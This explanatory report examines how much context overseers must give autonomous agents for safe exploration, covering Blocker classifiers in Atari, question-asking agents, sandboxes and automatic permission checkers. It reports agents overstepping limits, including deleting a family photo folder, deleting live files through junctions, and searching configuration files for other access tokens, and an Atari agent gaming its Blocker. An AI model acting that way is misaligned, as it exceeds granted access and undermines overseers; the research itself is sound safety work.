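# How much context people must give an autonomous agent for it to explore safely

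## What the question is and how it is measured

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal. Current agents write software, sort files and operate websites for people, and older ones learned to play video games or control robots. All of them have to explore, which means taking actions whose results they cannot yet predict, to learn or to find a way to finish a task. The person in charge of an agent, its overseer, usually has knowledge that the agent lacks, called context, such as which files matter or which machines belong to someone else. Passing it on takes the overseer's time, and an agent that has to wait for it works more slowly, so the question of how much context an agent needs to explore safely is about time as well as harm.

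In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that works directly on a user's files, to organise his wife's desktop. He gave it permission to delete temporary Office files, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The agent also deleted a folder that it had treated as separate and empty. The folder held 15 years of family photographs, as Landymore reported in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. The command bypassed the computer's trash and the usual recovery tools failed. Davidov got the files back only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. The account is his own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records it as an allegation. If it is accurate, the agent didn't know that the folder was full, which nobody in the household would have thought to mention. Asking for permission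 might not have helped either, because Davidov could well have agreed to the removal of an empty folder.

### Two forms of exploration

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that scored well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines exploration as taking actions that do not look best on current information but that teach the agent about its environment. Simple exploration methods pick an action at random now and then, or treat every untried action as promising, and make no attempt to avoid danger. The worst result in an Atari game is a lost life, but a robot helicopter that tries the wrong action can crash.

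The usual model of this problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), M = (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another, R gives the reward, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a small grid where the goal gives a reward of +1, each lava pit gives −200 and every other square gives 0. An agent that starts without knowing T or R can learn the penalty for lava only by stepping into it.

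Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state the general problem in *Trial without Error*. An agent that learns from rewards alone, without a predictive model of its surroundings, will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Later theorists proved this. An overseer who knows where the lava is can teach the agent to avoid it without letting the agent fall in. In the scheme that Abel and colleagues describe, the person checks each proposed move. If the move leads into lava, the person blocks it, leaves the agent where it is and sends it a reward of −200 or lower, which makes the agent less likely to try the move again.

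A language-model agent starts with far more prior knowledge. Its training covered file systems and databases in general, though not the particular ones in front of it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) define exploration for such agents as probing an unfamiliar environment to uncover its states, objects, tools and hidden constraints. They observe that agents often commit too early to a plan drawn from training. They therefore give the agent a fixed number of steps with no task, have it write a summary of what it found, and only then assign the task. They score the first phase by coverage, the fraction of a prepared list of facts that the agent discovers, so an agent that finds 30 of 40 facts scores 75%. The score doesn't count damage the agent causes, which hardly matters in the simulated households and crafting games where they ran their experiments but would matter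 on a live server.

An agent can overstep a limit just by reading files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of permission checks in the company's coding agent, describes an agent that hit an authentication error and searched configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for one. The search changed no files, but the tokens might have belonged to a different task.

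An agent also discovers that it lacks information by exploring. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each task and gave the agent a tool for asking about them. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the task description. Banning exploration would therefore prevent many of the questions an overseer would want the agent to ask.

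### What context contains and when it arrives

Some of the context people give an agent concerns what is unacceptable. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning may drive slowly but must not hit a pedestrian. They leave it to the overseer to judge which actions qualify. Similarly, a catastrophe is an outcome that the overseer rules out from the start, usually because nobody can undo it.

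Other context concerns what the overseer has authorised. An agent's scope is the set of systems and data it has permission to touch and the kinds of action it has permission to take. An action can be out of scope without being catastrophic. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (disused lines of work in a code repository). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

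Facts about the surroundings are separate from rules, because an agent can know a rule and still fail to see that it applies. In September 2026 TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retold a developer's account, first posted on Reddit, of a coding agent told to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

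Finally, there are wishes the person has not stated. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. In one of the database tasks that Trinh and colleagues describe, the request covers "countries in the Middle East", and users differ over which countries those are. A wrong guess there produces the wrong answer without breaking any prohibition.

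Anthropic's engineers make a related distinction between overeager agents, which understand the goal but go beyond what the user would approve, and agents that make honest mistakes because they misjudge what their actions will affect. A clearer statement of scope addresses overeagerness, but it would not have helped the developer with the junctions, who had stated the scope correctly.

An overseer can supply context before the task, through instructions or hard-coded limits. Once written, a rule takes little further effort because it covers every later action, but its author has to foresee the danger. Amodei and colleagues cite a robot helicopter with a built-in routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This approach works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but the researchers doubted that this would be true for an agent running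 a power grid.

An agent can also get context by asking for it. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes an agent of the same name that operates a computer and was trained to stop and ask when information is missing, when the task is ambiguous, or when the next step is irreversible and the user has not authorised it. This saves the overseer's time only if the agent recognises those moments. Asking also works only if the person pays attention. In the model in *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee, and a risky step is sure to end safely only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

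Under continuous oversight, the overseer watches every action, or approves each one before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces the bad ones. This does not depend on the agent recognizing what it doesn't know. The remaining option is to label actions afterwards as acceptable or not, so that training can apply the same judgement to new cases, but a label comes too late to prevent the action it describes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise argues that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control.

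### Four quantities to compare

Oversight burden is the human time and attention a method requires, counted in hours, labels, queries or interruptions. These units are hard to convert into one another, since ten interruptions spread over a day may disrupt concentration more than ten in one sitting. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring cognitive load alongside time for similar reasons.

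Limits crossed are the catastrophes and breaches of scope that still happen. Researchers report them as a count or as a false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. At a rate of 5%, the check lets through one harmful action if the agent attempts 20 dangerous ones, and 100 if it attempts 2,000.

Task performance is how well or how fast the agent does its job. It can be measured as a game score, the share of tasks finished, or regret, which is the shortfall against a reference such as the person the agent learns from. It must be measured separately from safety because an agent can finish a task by unsafe means. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop computers, keeps the original task instructions and adds hazards to the environment, but leaves a safe way to finish each task, in order to count how often agents succeed unsafely.

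A needless stop occurs when a check blocks or interrupts a harmless action. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless actions that are stopped this way. Counting needless stops requires some idea of what would have happened without them. *ReplayRCA* (2026) has an AI supervisor watch another agent and lets it replace one pending action per run. Interrupting an agent that would have succeeded counts against the supervisor, as does letting a mistake through. Agents can also ask needless questions. Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. An agent that asks 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5% even if it resolves 80% of the gaps.

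A hypothetical example shows how these quantities trade off against each other. An agent tidying a company's shared drive proposes 1,000 actions, at six seconds each. Twenty would delete files that someone still needs. The other 980 are harmless, including 400 that are also deletions. Each check takes the overseer 30 seconds, during which the agent waits.

| Arrangement | Overseer's time | Needed files lost | Harmless work done | Harmless actions stopped |
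|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | none | 20 | 980 actions in 100 min | 0 |
| Overseer approves every action | 500 min | 0 | 980 actions in 600 min | 980 |
| Agent asks at slight doubt | 100 min | 1 | 980 actions in 200 min | 181 |
| Agent asks only at strong doubt | 20 min | 6 | 980 actions in 120 min | 26 |
| A rule forbids all deletion | 1 min | 0 | 580 actions in 100 min | 400 |

Raising the threshold from slight to strong doubt saves the overseer 80 minutes, but the agent destroys five more files. The figure of zero files lost when every action needs approval holds only if the overseer reads the thousandth request as carefully as the first, and Anthropic's engineers report that people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely. Suppose that 15 of the 20 needed files are in one folder, and the overseer spends a minute beforehand telling the agent to leave that folder alone. The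 agent then destroys five files without any checks, one fewer than it did with 20 minutes of questions. Giving the agent a well-chosen fact can therefore reduce harm without adding stops, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another.

Anthropic measured this kind of trade-off in its automatic checker. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage that rechecked the blocked actions cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions let through to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because the sample included only 52 dangerous actions.

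The overseer does not need exact knowledge. Abel and colleagues consider a person whose estimates of each action's long-run value are wrong by at most β, and who blocks every action that appears more than 2β worse than the apparent best. The best action always survives because, at worst, the person underrates it by β and overrates a rival by β. Any other action that survives is at most 4β worse than the best. On the lava grid, an overseer whose estimates err by up to 10 points would still block every 200-point fall, because no surviving action can be more than 40 points worse than the best. The 4β limit applies to each choice separately, so small losses can still add up over a long task.

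### What a sandbox or simulation can replace

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach. An overseer who confines an agent to one project folder doesn't have to explain why the other folders matter. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for its coding agent that limits which files the agent may change and which servers it may contact. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with an open network connection could send out secret keys, and an agent with free access to files could escape the sandbox and reach the network. In internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. However, every new capability needs configuration, and any work that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

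A boundary that applied to the real location of files would have saved the developer's live data, whatever the junctions looked like to the agent. It would have protected Davidov's photographs less, because they were among the files he had asked the agent to organise. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent can still modify any project folder its sandbox leaves writable, and can leak any data it can read if it has network access. People still have to tell the agent what they want done inside the boundary.

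Simulation lets an agent make its mistakes in a model of the world. Abel and colleagues describe a version in which the agent practises in a simulator with its own transitions and rewards while a person watches, then moves to the real environment once the person judges it ready. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would always be necessary, since no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. Saunders and colleagues add that people are especially hard to simulate, because they change their behaviour in response to an AI system, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people. A simulator's builders must also know about a hazard to include it, so they still supply part of the context.

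### The problem as researchers stated it in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents. They asked how to keep exploratory actions from having negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. This framing allows some harm if the agent learns enough from it, but a year later Saunders and colleagues aimed for no catastrophes at all.

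"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) reviews several approaches to safe exploration, including penalties for risk, learning from demonstrations, and free exploration within a region where people can still rescue the agent, such as a quadcopter flying high above the ground. It also considers having a human check potentially unsafe actions, but notes that an agent may take too many exploratory actions for people to review, or take them too fast for people to judge. Human time is also limited when training an agent to clean an office. A user could evaluate the work well by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so the agent must learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt.

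They wrote that human oversight works only if the agent can judge well which exploratory actions are risky and has something safe to do while it waits for an answer. A coding agent can usually just pause, but a helicopter in flight can't. In their 2017 experiments, Saunders and colleagues avoided both requirements by slowing Atari games down and having a person watch every frame.

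## A person blocking dangerous moves in Atari games

In 2017 Saunders and colleagues thought the only way to guarantee that an agent never causes a catastrophe was to have a person, or an equally reliable automatic overseer, check every action before it takes effect. Two of them had already worked with Abel and colleagues on the lava grid, where a program acted as the overseer because a real person would have had too much to do. For the Atari games, Saunders and colleagues used real people and worked out how much human labour harder tasks would need. In their scheme, human-intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), a person watches the agent for a few hours and then a classifier takes over.

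### How the classifier takes over

As on the lava grid, the person blocks catastrophic actions and the agent receives a penalty for them. But here the person also replaces the blocked action with a safe one instead of leaving the agent where it is. The computer stores each proposed action with its screen and a label for whether the person blocked it.

The researchers then use these labels to train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict whether the person would block a given action on a given screen. Once the Blocker does well on labels held back from training, it takes over from the person and checks every later action, much as Anthropic's automatic checker does for its coding agent.

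In the experiments, Saunders and Sastry watched every frame as overseers while a new agent played a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. They then paused the game to train the Blocker, and afterwards the agent played at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours with only the Blocker overseeing it.

The Blocker scores how likely each action is to be catastrophic and blocks any action that scores above a threshold the researchers choose. They preferred blocking safe actions to missing catastrophes, but an agent blocked from almost every action can't learn the game. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn.

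The Blocker also needed a replacement for each blocked move. In Pong, the replacement was always to move the paddle up. In Space Invaders, the Blocker kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until it picked a move that the Blocker accepted. The move with the lowest danger score always stayed available, so the agent could never get stuck.

### What counted as a catastrophe

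Nobody minds if an Atari agent loses a life, so the researchers picked one outcome in each game and declared it catastrophic:

- In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the agent's paddle must not come close to the bottom of the screen. Ordinary players can go there freely.
- In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at aliens from behind barriers, the agent must not shoot its own barriers.
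- In Road Runner, where a bird flees from a coyote, the agent must not lose a life on the first level. It usually loses one by touching the coyote.

All three catastrophes are "locally avoidable", meaning the agent can prevent them by changing its action just before they happen. A paddle that is about to enter the forbidden zone only has to move up. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the mistake that made the ball unreachable may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

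This choice kept the overseer's job easy. The person didn't need to play the game well, only to recognise an imminent catastrophe and know one move that would avert it. Saunders and colleagues expected HIRL to be less useful for catastrophes that must be prevented earlier, and they point out that driving involves both kinds. Traffic also can't be slowed down to give the overseer time to react, and even on a computer, a slower pace may leave the agent with too little experience to learn from.

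### What happened in the three games

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the rate fell from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000. At the lower rate, an agent that plays 16 million frames still dies about 1,600 times.

The blocking did not seem to hold the agents back. The HIRL agents improved faster and scored much better than agents that received penalties but were free to cause catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues had worried that replacing moves would make the games harder to learn, since the same move would sometimes have a different effect.

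The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on. The researchers applied it to agents with other network designs, to one that used a different learning algorithm, and to one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all of these agents could still master the game. An overseer who has trained one good Blocker may therefore not have to train another for each new agent on the same task.

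Road Runner was harder. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could score extra points by dying in a way that an early Blocker did not recognise and then repeating the first level. The researchers looked for labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames on which they had trained this Blocker, and spent 20 minutes correcting them. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

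Those 20 minutes helped more than several extra hours of watching might have. They also show that the overseers made mistakes even in a short session when they knew exactly what to look for. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, the researchers reviewed recorded episodes and rechecked individual frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label. So a classifier trained on imperfect labels can help people find their own labeling errors.

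### Why penalties alone did not stop the catastrophes

The comparison agents began under the same human oversight. Afterwards nothing blocked their moves, but they received a large penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty exceeded the highest total score the agent could reach, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. In Space Invaders the penalty could not be that large, because the learning method reduced every reward to +1 or −1. The agents' catastrophe rate fell to a low level but never seemed to approach zero in any of the games.

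Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on new data. ("Catastrophic" refers to the loss of knowledge, not to catastrophes in the game.) Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no examples of the penalty. Further training adjusts the network to other situations and can weaken what it learned about the zone. Eventually the agent enters the zone again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it.

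Another possible explanation is that the agent entered the zone by chance, because it picked its moves partly at random. To separate the two explanations, the researchers counted how often a blocked agent tried to enter the zone with learning switched on or off, and with or without randomness in its choices.

| How the agent chose moves | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
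| Partly at random | On | 0.012 |
| Always its top choice | On | 0.079 |
| Partly at random | Off | 0.003 |
| Always its top choice | Off | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not reduce the attempts while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did, with or without the randomness. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten.

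An agent taught only through penalties can forget what it learned, so its overseer may have to let it repeat its worst mistakes for as long as it keeps learning. The Blocker avoids this because it is a separate network that stops training once the person leaves. The agent can still forget the rule, so the Blocker has to stay in place permanently to enforce it.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time, C, from the number of frames the person has to look at. If N_all is the number of frames and t_human is the average time per frame, then

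C = t_human × N_all.

Most of those frames show nothing dangerous. The Blocker needs a certain number of examples of attempted catastrophes, N_cat, and the person has to watch until the agent has produced them. Let ρ be the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, so that ρ = N_all / N_cat. Then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

In Pong the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, the agent tried to enter the zone once every 166 frames, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. That comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of the person's time.

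The value of ρ was low because a new agent blunders constantly. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 111 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

A more careful agent attempts catastrophic actions less often, so a person must watch it longer to collect each example. The person watched the new agent for a little over two minutes per example, but would have to watch the careful one for 22 hours. An overseer might still want a Blocker for the careful agent, because it could behave less carefully in a new environment. Even if it didn't, one attempt per 100,000 frames would mean 1,000 attempts over 100 million frames.

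Even if a person labelled each frame in 0.1 seconds, which the researchers assume is the fastest anyone could judge one, the careful Pong agent would still need two weeks of continuous labelling. They also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms in which walking off a ledge could count as a catastrophe. An agent of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and they estimated that watching it would take at least a year.

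| Case | Frames to watch | Time per frame | Overseer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, new agent | 19,920 | 0.8 s | 4.4 hours |
| Pong, careful agent | 12 million | 0.8 s | 111 days |
| Pong, careful agent, fastest possible labelling | 12 million | 0.1 s | 14 days |
| Montezuma's Revenge, at the Pong labelling speed | 100 million | 0.8 s | 2.5 years |

The same problem occurred on a smaller scale in Space Invaders. After the person had blocked shots at the left barrier a few times, the agent stayed at the far left of the screen, where it could not hit anything forbidden. It rarely went near the other two barriers, so the person had almost no chance to label shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated it would take 70 hours to collect enough examples this way. They solved the problem by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

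That fix works only if the overseer already knows where the dangers are and can place the agent next to them. The formula also takes N_cat as given, although N_cat depends on how varied the catastrophes are. A Blocker could learn the single forbidden zone in Pong from 120 examples, but 20,000 labelled frames from Road Runner did not cover all the ways to die on one level.

### How later researchers reduced the work

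Saunders and colleagues proposed several remedies, including agents that learn from less data, agents that seek out catastrophes early, and a system that calls the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation. Later researchers tried versions of each.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) reduced the number of steps a person has to watch. The agent learns to predict what each action will do and uses those predictions to plan. Its successful runs then become the starting point for ordinary trial and error. The person blocks dangerous actions for only the first 1,000 steps, which would take about 13 minutes at the Pong labelling speed.

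They tested the method on two small grids, one with fire and one with water. During training, their planning agent caused 7 catastrophes on the fire grid and 22 on the water grid, compared with 54 and 157 for an agent that had a Blocker but did no planning. Planning also produced better training data for the Blocker. On the water grid, a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps from the planning agent agreed with the person on 89% of test cases, compared with 78% when the training data came from the agent without planning.

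The Blocker from the planning agent had caught every dangerous action in that test, but the agent still fell into the water 22 times during training. Saunders and colleagues had warned that a test on earlier data can make a Blocker look safer than it is, because an agent reaches new situations as it learns. That may have happened here. About a fifth of the actions that the Blocker stopped in the test were harmless.

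In *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the person doesn't have to watch the agent. When its surroundings look unfamiliar, the agent pauses, offers two possible actions and asks its "parent" to choose one or reject both. On the paper's grid, the surroundings are the four neighbouring cells, and the agent asks with probability p to the power f, where f is the number of questions it has already asked in the same surroundings. With p = 0.5, it always asks the first time, half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. With p = 0.99, it would still ask about nine times out of ten after ten questions.

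Frye and Feige trained agents on an island grid where stepping into the water kills the agent. They ran each method 1,000 times and averaged the number of deaths before the agent found the best route.

| Method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Questions about past actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 2,300 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback on past actions only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
| Asking when unfamiliar, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
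| Asking when unfamiliar, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The agent that got feedback after acting and the most cautious agent each asked about 50 questions, so overseeing them took nearly the same effort. The agent that got feedback after acting died 47 times, while the most cautious agent died less than once on average because the overseer answered its questions before it acted.

The parent in these experiments was a program that always gave the right answer, and the grid was so small that the agent soon knew all of it. In a larger world, the agent would need a reliable way to tell that a place is new. Saunders and colleagues had set a strict standard for any such system. Whenever a new kind of catastrophe is possible, the system must either block the action or make sure that a person is checking. An agent that looks only at neighbouring cells cannot meet this standard if the danger depends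 on something further away. *Parenting autonomous agents for AI Safety*, a post from Faculty, the London company where the method originated, says the developers still had to find out whether the method used human input efficiently enough to be practical.

Both of these methods handle dangers that the agent can avoid at the last moment. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021; unrelated to the 2026 paper of the same title) deals with dangers that require earlier action. Before each move, the agent uses a learned world model to predict the next few steps, and a group of Blockers rates their danger. If the danger is too high, a planner replaces the move. In one task, a puck must reach a target without touching an obstacle. In one version of the task the puck brakes slowly, so it must begin to stop several steps ahead. The paper's adaptation of HIRL, which judged only the current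 move, worked when the puck could stop at once but failed on the slow-braking version. The look-ahead method came close to zero catastrophes on both.

The overseer worked for about three hours on the simpler tasks and five on a simulated four-legged walker. People needed only 0.1 seconds per label because they marked just the collision, and the model determined when the agent should have braked. To make collisions more common, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent near the obstacle and hid the penalties so that it would not learn to keep away too soon. These choices lowered both t_human and ρ in the formula. Delaying the agent's learning in this way is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine, preventing a collision on each attempt would depend on the person's reactions.

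Xu and colleagues also addressed forgetting by storing dangerous and safe experiences separately and training on equal amounts of both, so that training kept including the rare dangerous ones. Someone still had to decide how many steps ahead the agent should look, and the researchers acknowledge that this requires some understanding of the task.

### Learning more from each intervention

More recently, researchers have tried to get more information from each moment of human attention. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained a simulated car to drive through heavy traffic. Their system draws the car's predicted path for the next second on the screen, so the person watching can see a crash coming without working out what the car will do. If the path looks dangerous, the person takes the controls.

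Most earlier methods applied such a correction only to the moment it was made, so the car would often repeat the mistake a fraction of a second later and the person would have to step in again. Cai and colleagues assume that the person would also prefer the corrected action over the car's own choice in the next few predicted positions, and they train the car on all of them.

The car learns little about the danger ahead if there are too few positions, but the correction may no longer suit the later positions if there are too many. Four steps, or less than half a second, worked best for driving.

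With real people, training took 12 minutes. The person controlled the car for 2,900 of 10,000 steps, and the car then completed 76% of its test drives without help. The strongest competing method, which also relied on a person to step in, used 4,900 steps of human control and reached 46%. A car trained only by copying 20,000 steps of human driving never completed a drive. In a separate test with a program as the expert, removing the lessons about predicted positions cut the success rate from 81% to 42%, although the expert spent slightly more time in control.

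These 12 minutes are hard to compare with the 4.5 hours in Atari, because the person still had to watch throughout and drive well, whereas the Atari overseers only had to recognise danger. The trained car failed on about a quarter of its test drives, with no Blocker to catch its mistakes. The method also assumes that the person always knows the best correction, and Cai and colleagues tested it only in simulation. Related work with physical robots addresses inconsistent corrections (*GAINS*, 2026), the burden of constant vigilance (Liu et al., 2026, *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*), and the timing of takeovers (*UniIntervene++*, 2026).

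Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible for a person to watch continuously, so in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* they move the person's work into a simulator built from recordings of past driving. The person plays in the simulator for a few minutes and can crash freely, then compares pairs of short clips and says which is better and whether safety was the reason.

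The person's reason for preferring a clip changes how strongly the comparison counts. For example, a clip that the person simply likes better might get a label of 0.75, while one preferred because the other is unsafe gets 1. Saunders and colleagues had suggested collecting explanations for a similar purpose, since a "blocked" label alone doesn't show what was wrong. In tests with real users on a car-racing game, the explanations could make the car safer in the ways people had named, but sometimes worsened its performance or other aspects of its safety. The car can still do something unsafe once it drives for real if the comparisons did not cover that danger.

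Blocking also leaves out what the person wants the agent to achieve. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that receive no score and learn only from an overseer's emergency stops. In one example, the overseer stops a spacecraft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

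Pronovost and colleagues explain this by considering which behaviours would avoid intervention. Only the best behaviour does so if the overseer steps in whenever the agent departs from the best action, but if the overseer steps in for just one bad action, a huge range of behaviours remains, much of it useless. They therefore begin with an agent that already has some idea of the task, for instance from copying demonstrations, and penalise it both for interventions and for straying from its original behaviour. With this change the spacecraft landed. The Atari agents never faced this problem, because they could learn what to aim for from the game score, and the person only had to mark what was forbidden.

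## Working out which changes to the world are allowed

The Atari overseers marked forbidden moves while the agent was playing. A household or office robot could instead ask what is forbidden before it acts, if it can tell which questions matter. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) studied a robot that knows its task and can predict the effects of its actions, but doesn't know which ones its user would mind.

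A side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings while pursuing a goal, but that isn't part of that goal. Many side effects are harmless, and a cleaning robot can't work without moving around and opening doors. But if it leaves a door open, the cat may get out. Users rarely have the time or foresight to tell the robot about every object in a building, and they may wrongly assume that it already knows not to let the cat out.

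Zhang and colleagues describe the world as a list of features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The robot sorts them into three groups:

- Free features may change, such as the robot's own location.
- Locked features must never change, such as the position of a priceless vase.
- Unknown features are those the user has not mentioned.

The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. If its model of the world and the user's answers are correct, it never causes an unwanted change to anything on the list. Because of this caution, it may have to take a slow route or may find no route.

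### Finding the questions that matter

In the paper's main example, a robot must cross an office and turn off a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet. The alternatives require opening a door and either moving one of two boxes, which may contain something fragile, or walking around them. The office also has a third box and another closed door, but no sensible plan would involve changing either, whatever the user allowed, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

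A feature is relevant if the best plan would change it under at least one possible set of answers. To find these features, the robot first plans as if it were allowed to change every feature it is unsure about, and notes what the plan would change. It then locks some of those features, plans again, and continues until no new features turn up. It can skip a combination of locked features if an earlier plan changes none of them. The office has four relevant features, which give 16 combinations, and the robot can skip 11 of them.

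Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel and there are 20 unknown features. It knows a 20-minute route that changes nothing. Crossing a carpet would save 12 minutes. Opening a door and moving a box would save 9, and opening the door but walking around the box would save 6. No useful route changes any of the other 17 features.

The robot asks about the carpet first. If the user allows it, the robot has its best route after one question. Otherwise it asks about the door. If the door is locked too, the box no longer matters and the robot takes the long route. It asks about the box only if the door is free, so it never needs more than three questions.

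### Choosing by minimax regret

Zhang and colleagues mainly consider a stricter case, in which the robot may interrupt the user only once and ask about at most k features. A cautious robot can't choose its question by comparing results under the worst possible answers, because in that case everything is locked and no question helps.

They use regret instead, which here means how much better the robot could have done with a different question. Let F be the set of features that are really free, and let u(Q, F) be the value of the robot's best permitted plan after it asks about the features in Q. The maximum regret of Q is

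MR(Q) = max over Q′ and F of [u(Q′, F) − u(Q, F)],

where Q′ is any question about the same number of features. The minimax-regret question is the one with the smallest MR(Q). For the parcel robot with k = 2, the calculation looks like this:

| Robot asks about | Worst case for that question | Best possible saving | Robot's saving | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Door and box free, carpet locked | 9 min | 6 min | 3 min |
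| Carpet and box | Door and box free, carpet locked | 9 min | 0 min | 9 min |
| Door and box | Only the carpet free | 12 min | 0 min | 12 min |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door, because its route will then be at most three minutes slower than the one it would have taken after asking the best pair of questions. Asking about the door and the box would tell it whether it may take the second-fastest route, but this pair has the highest regret because the user might have allowed the carpet.

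The minimax regret criterion comes from earlier work on asking people about rewards. In the experiments reported in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), plans chosen by this criterion came much closer to the best plan than plans chosen for their worst-case value.

### How well the questions worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated office of 6 × 6 squares with ten carpets in random places. The robot didn't know which carpets it could dirty, and crossing a carpet was usually more efficient than going around it. One safe path was always available. The researchers ran 1,500 trials with different layouts and scored each question from 0, for the lowest possible maximum regret, to 1, for a question from which the robot learned nothing.

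Their algorithm always found a question that scored 0. An exhaustive search did too, but it became so slow as k grew that they report its running time only up to k = 3. The best of the other methods was a greedy one that repeatedly adds the features that look best at the moment. It often matched the new algorithm when k was small but fell behind as k increased. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random questions did well. The new algorithm's advantage was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four.

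This score favours a method designed to minimise maximum regret, so the researchers also measured average regret, assuming that the user permits each change with some fixed probability. The algorithm still beat the greedy method except when the user was almost certain to refuse or almost certain to agree.

In another version, the robot could open a door as long as it closed it again. The greedy method used both of its questions on one door, asking whether it could open the door and whether it had to close it. The new algorithm asked about the door and the carpet, since closing a door takes only one extra step.

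This robot acts only on permissions that the user has confirmed, so a poor choice of question can't make it less safe. On larger problems, it can use rough shortcuts to choose its questions, and the only downside is lost time. However, the safety guarantee depends on the user answering correctly, which the simulated user always did.

### When no safe plan is known

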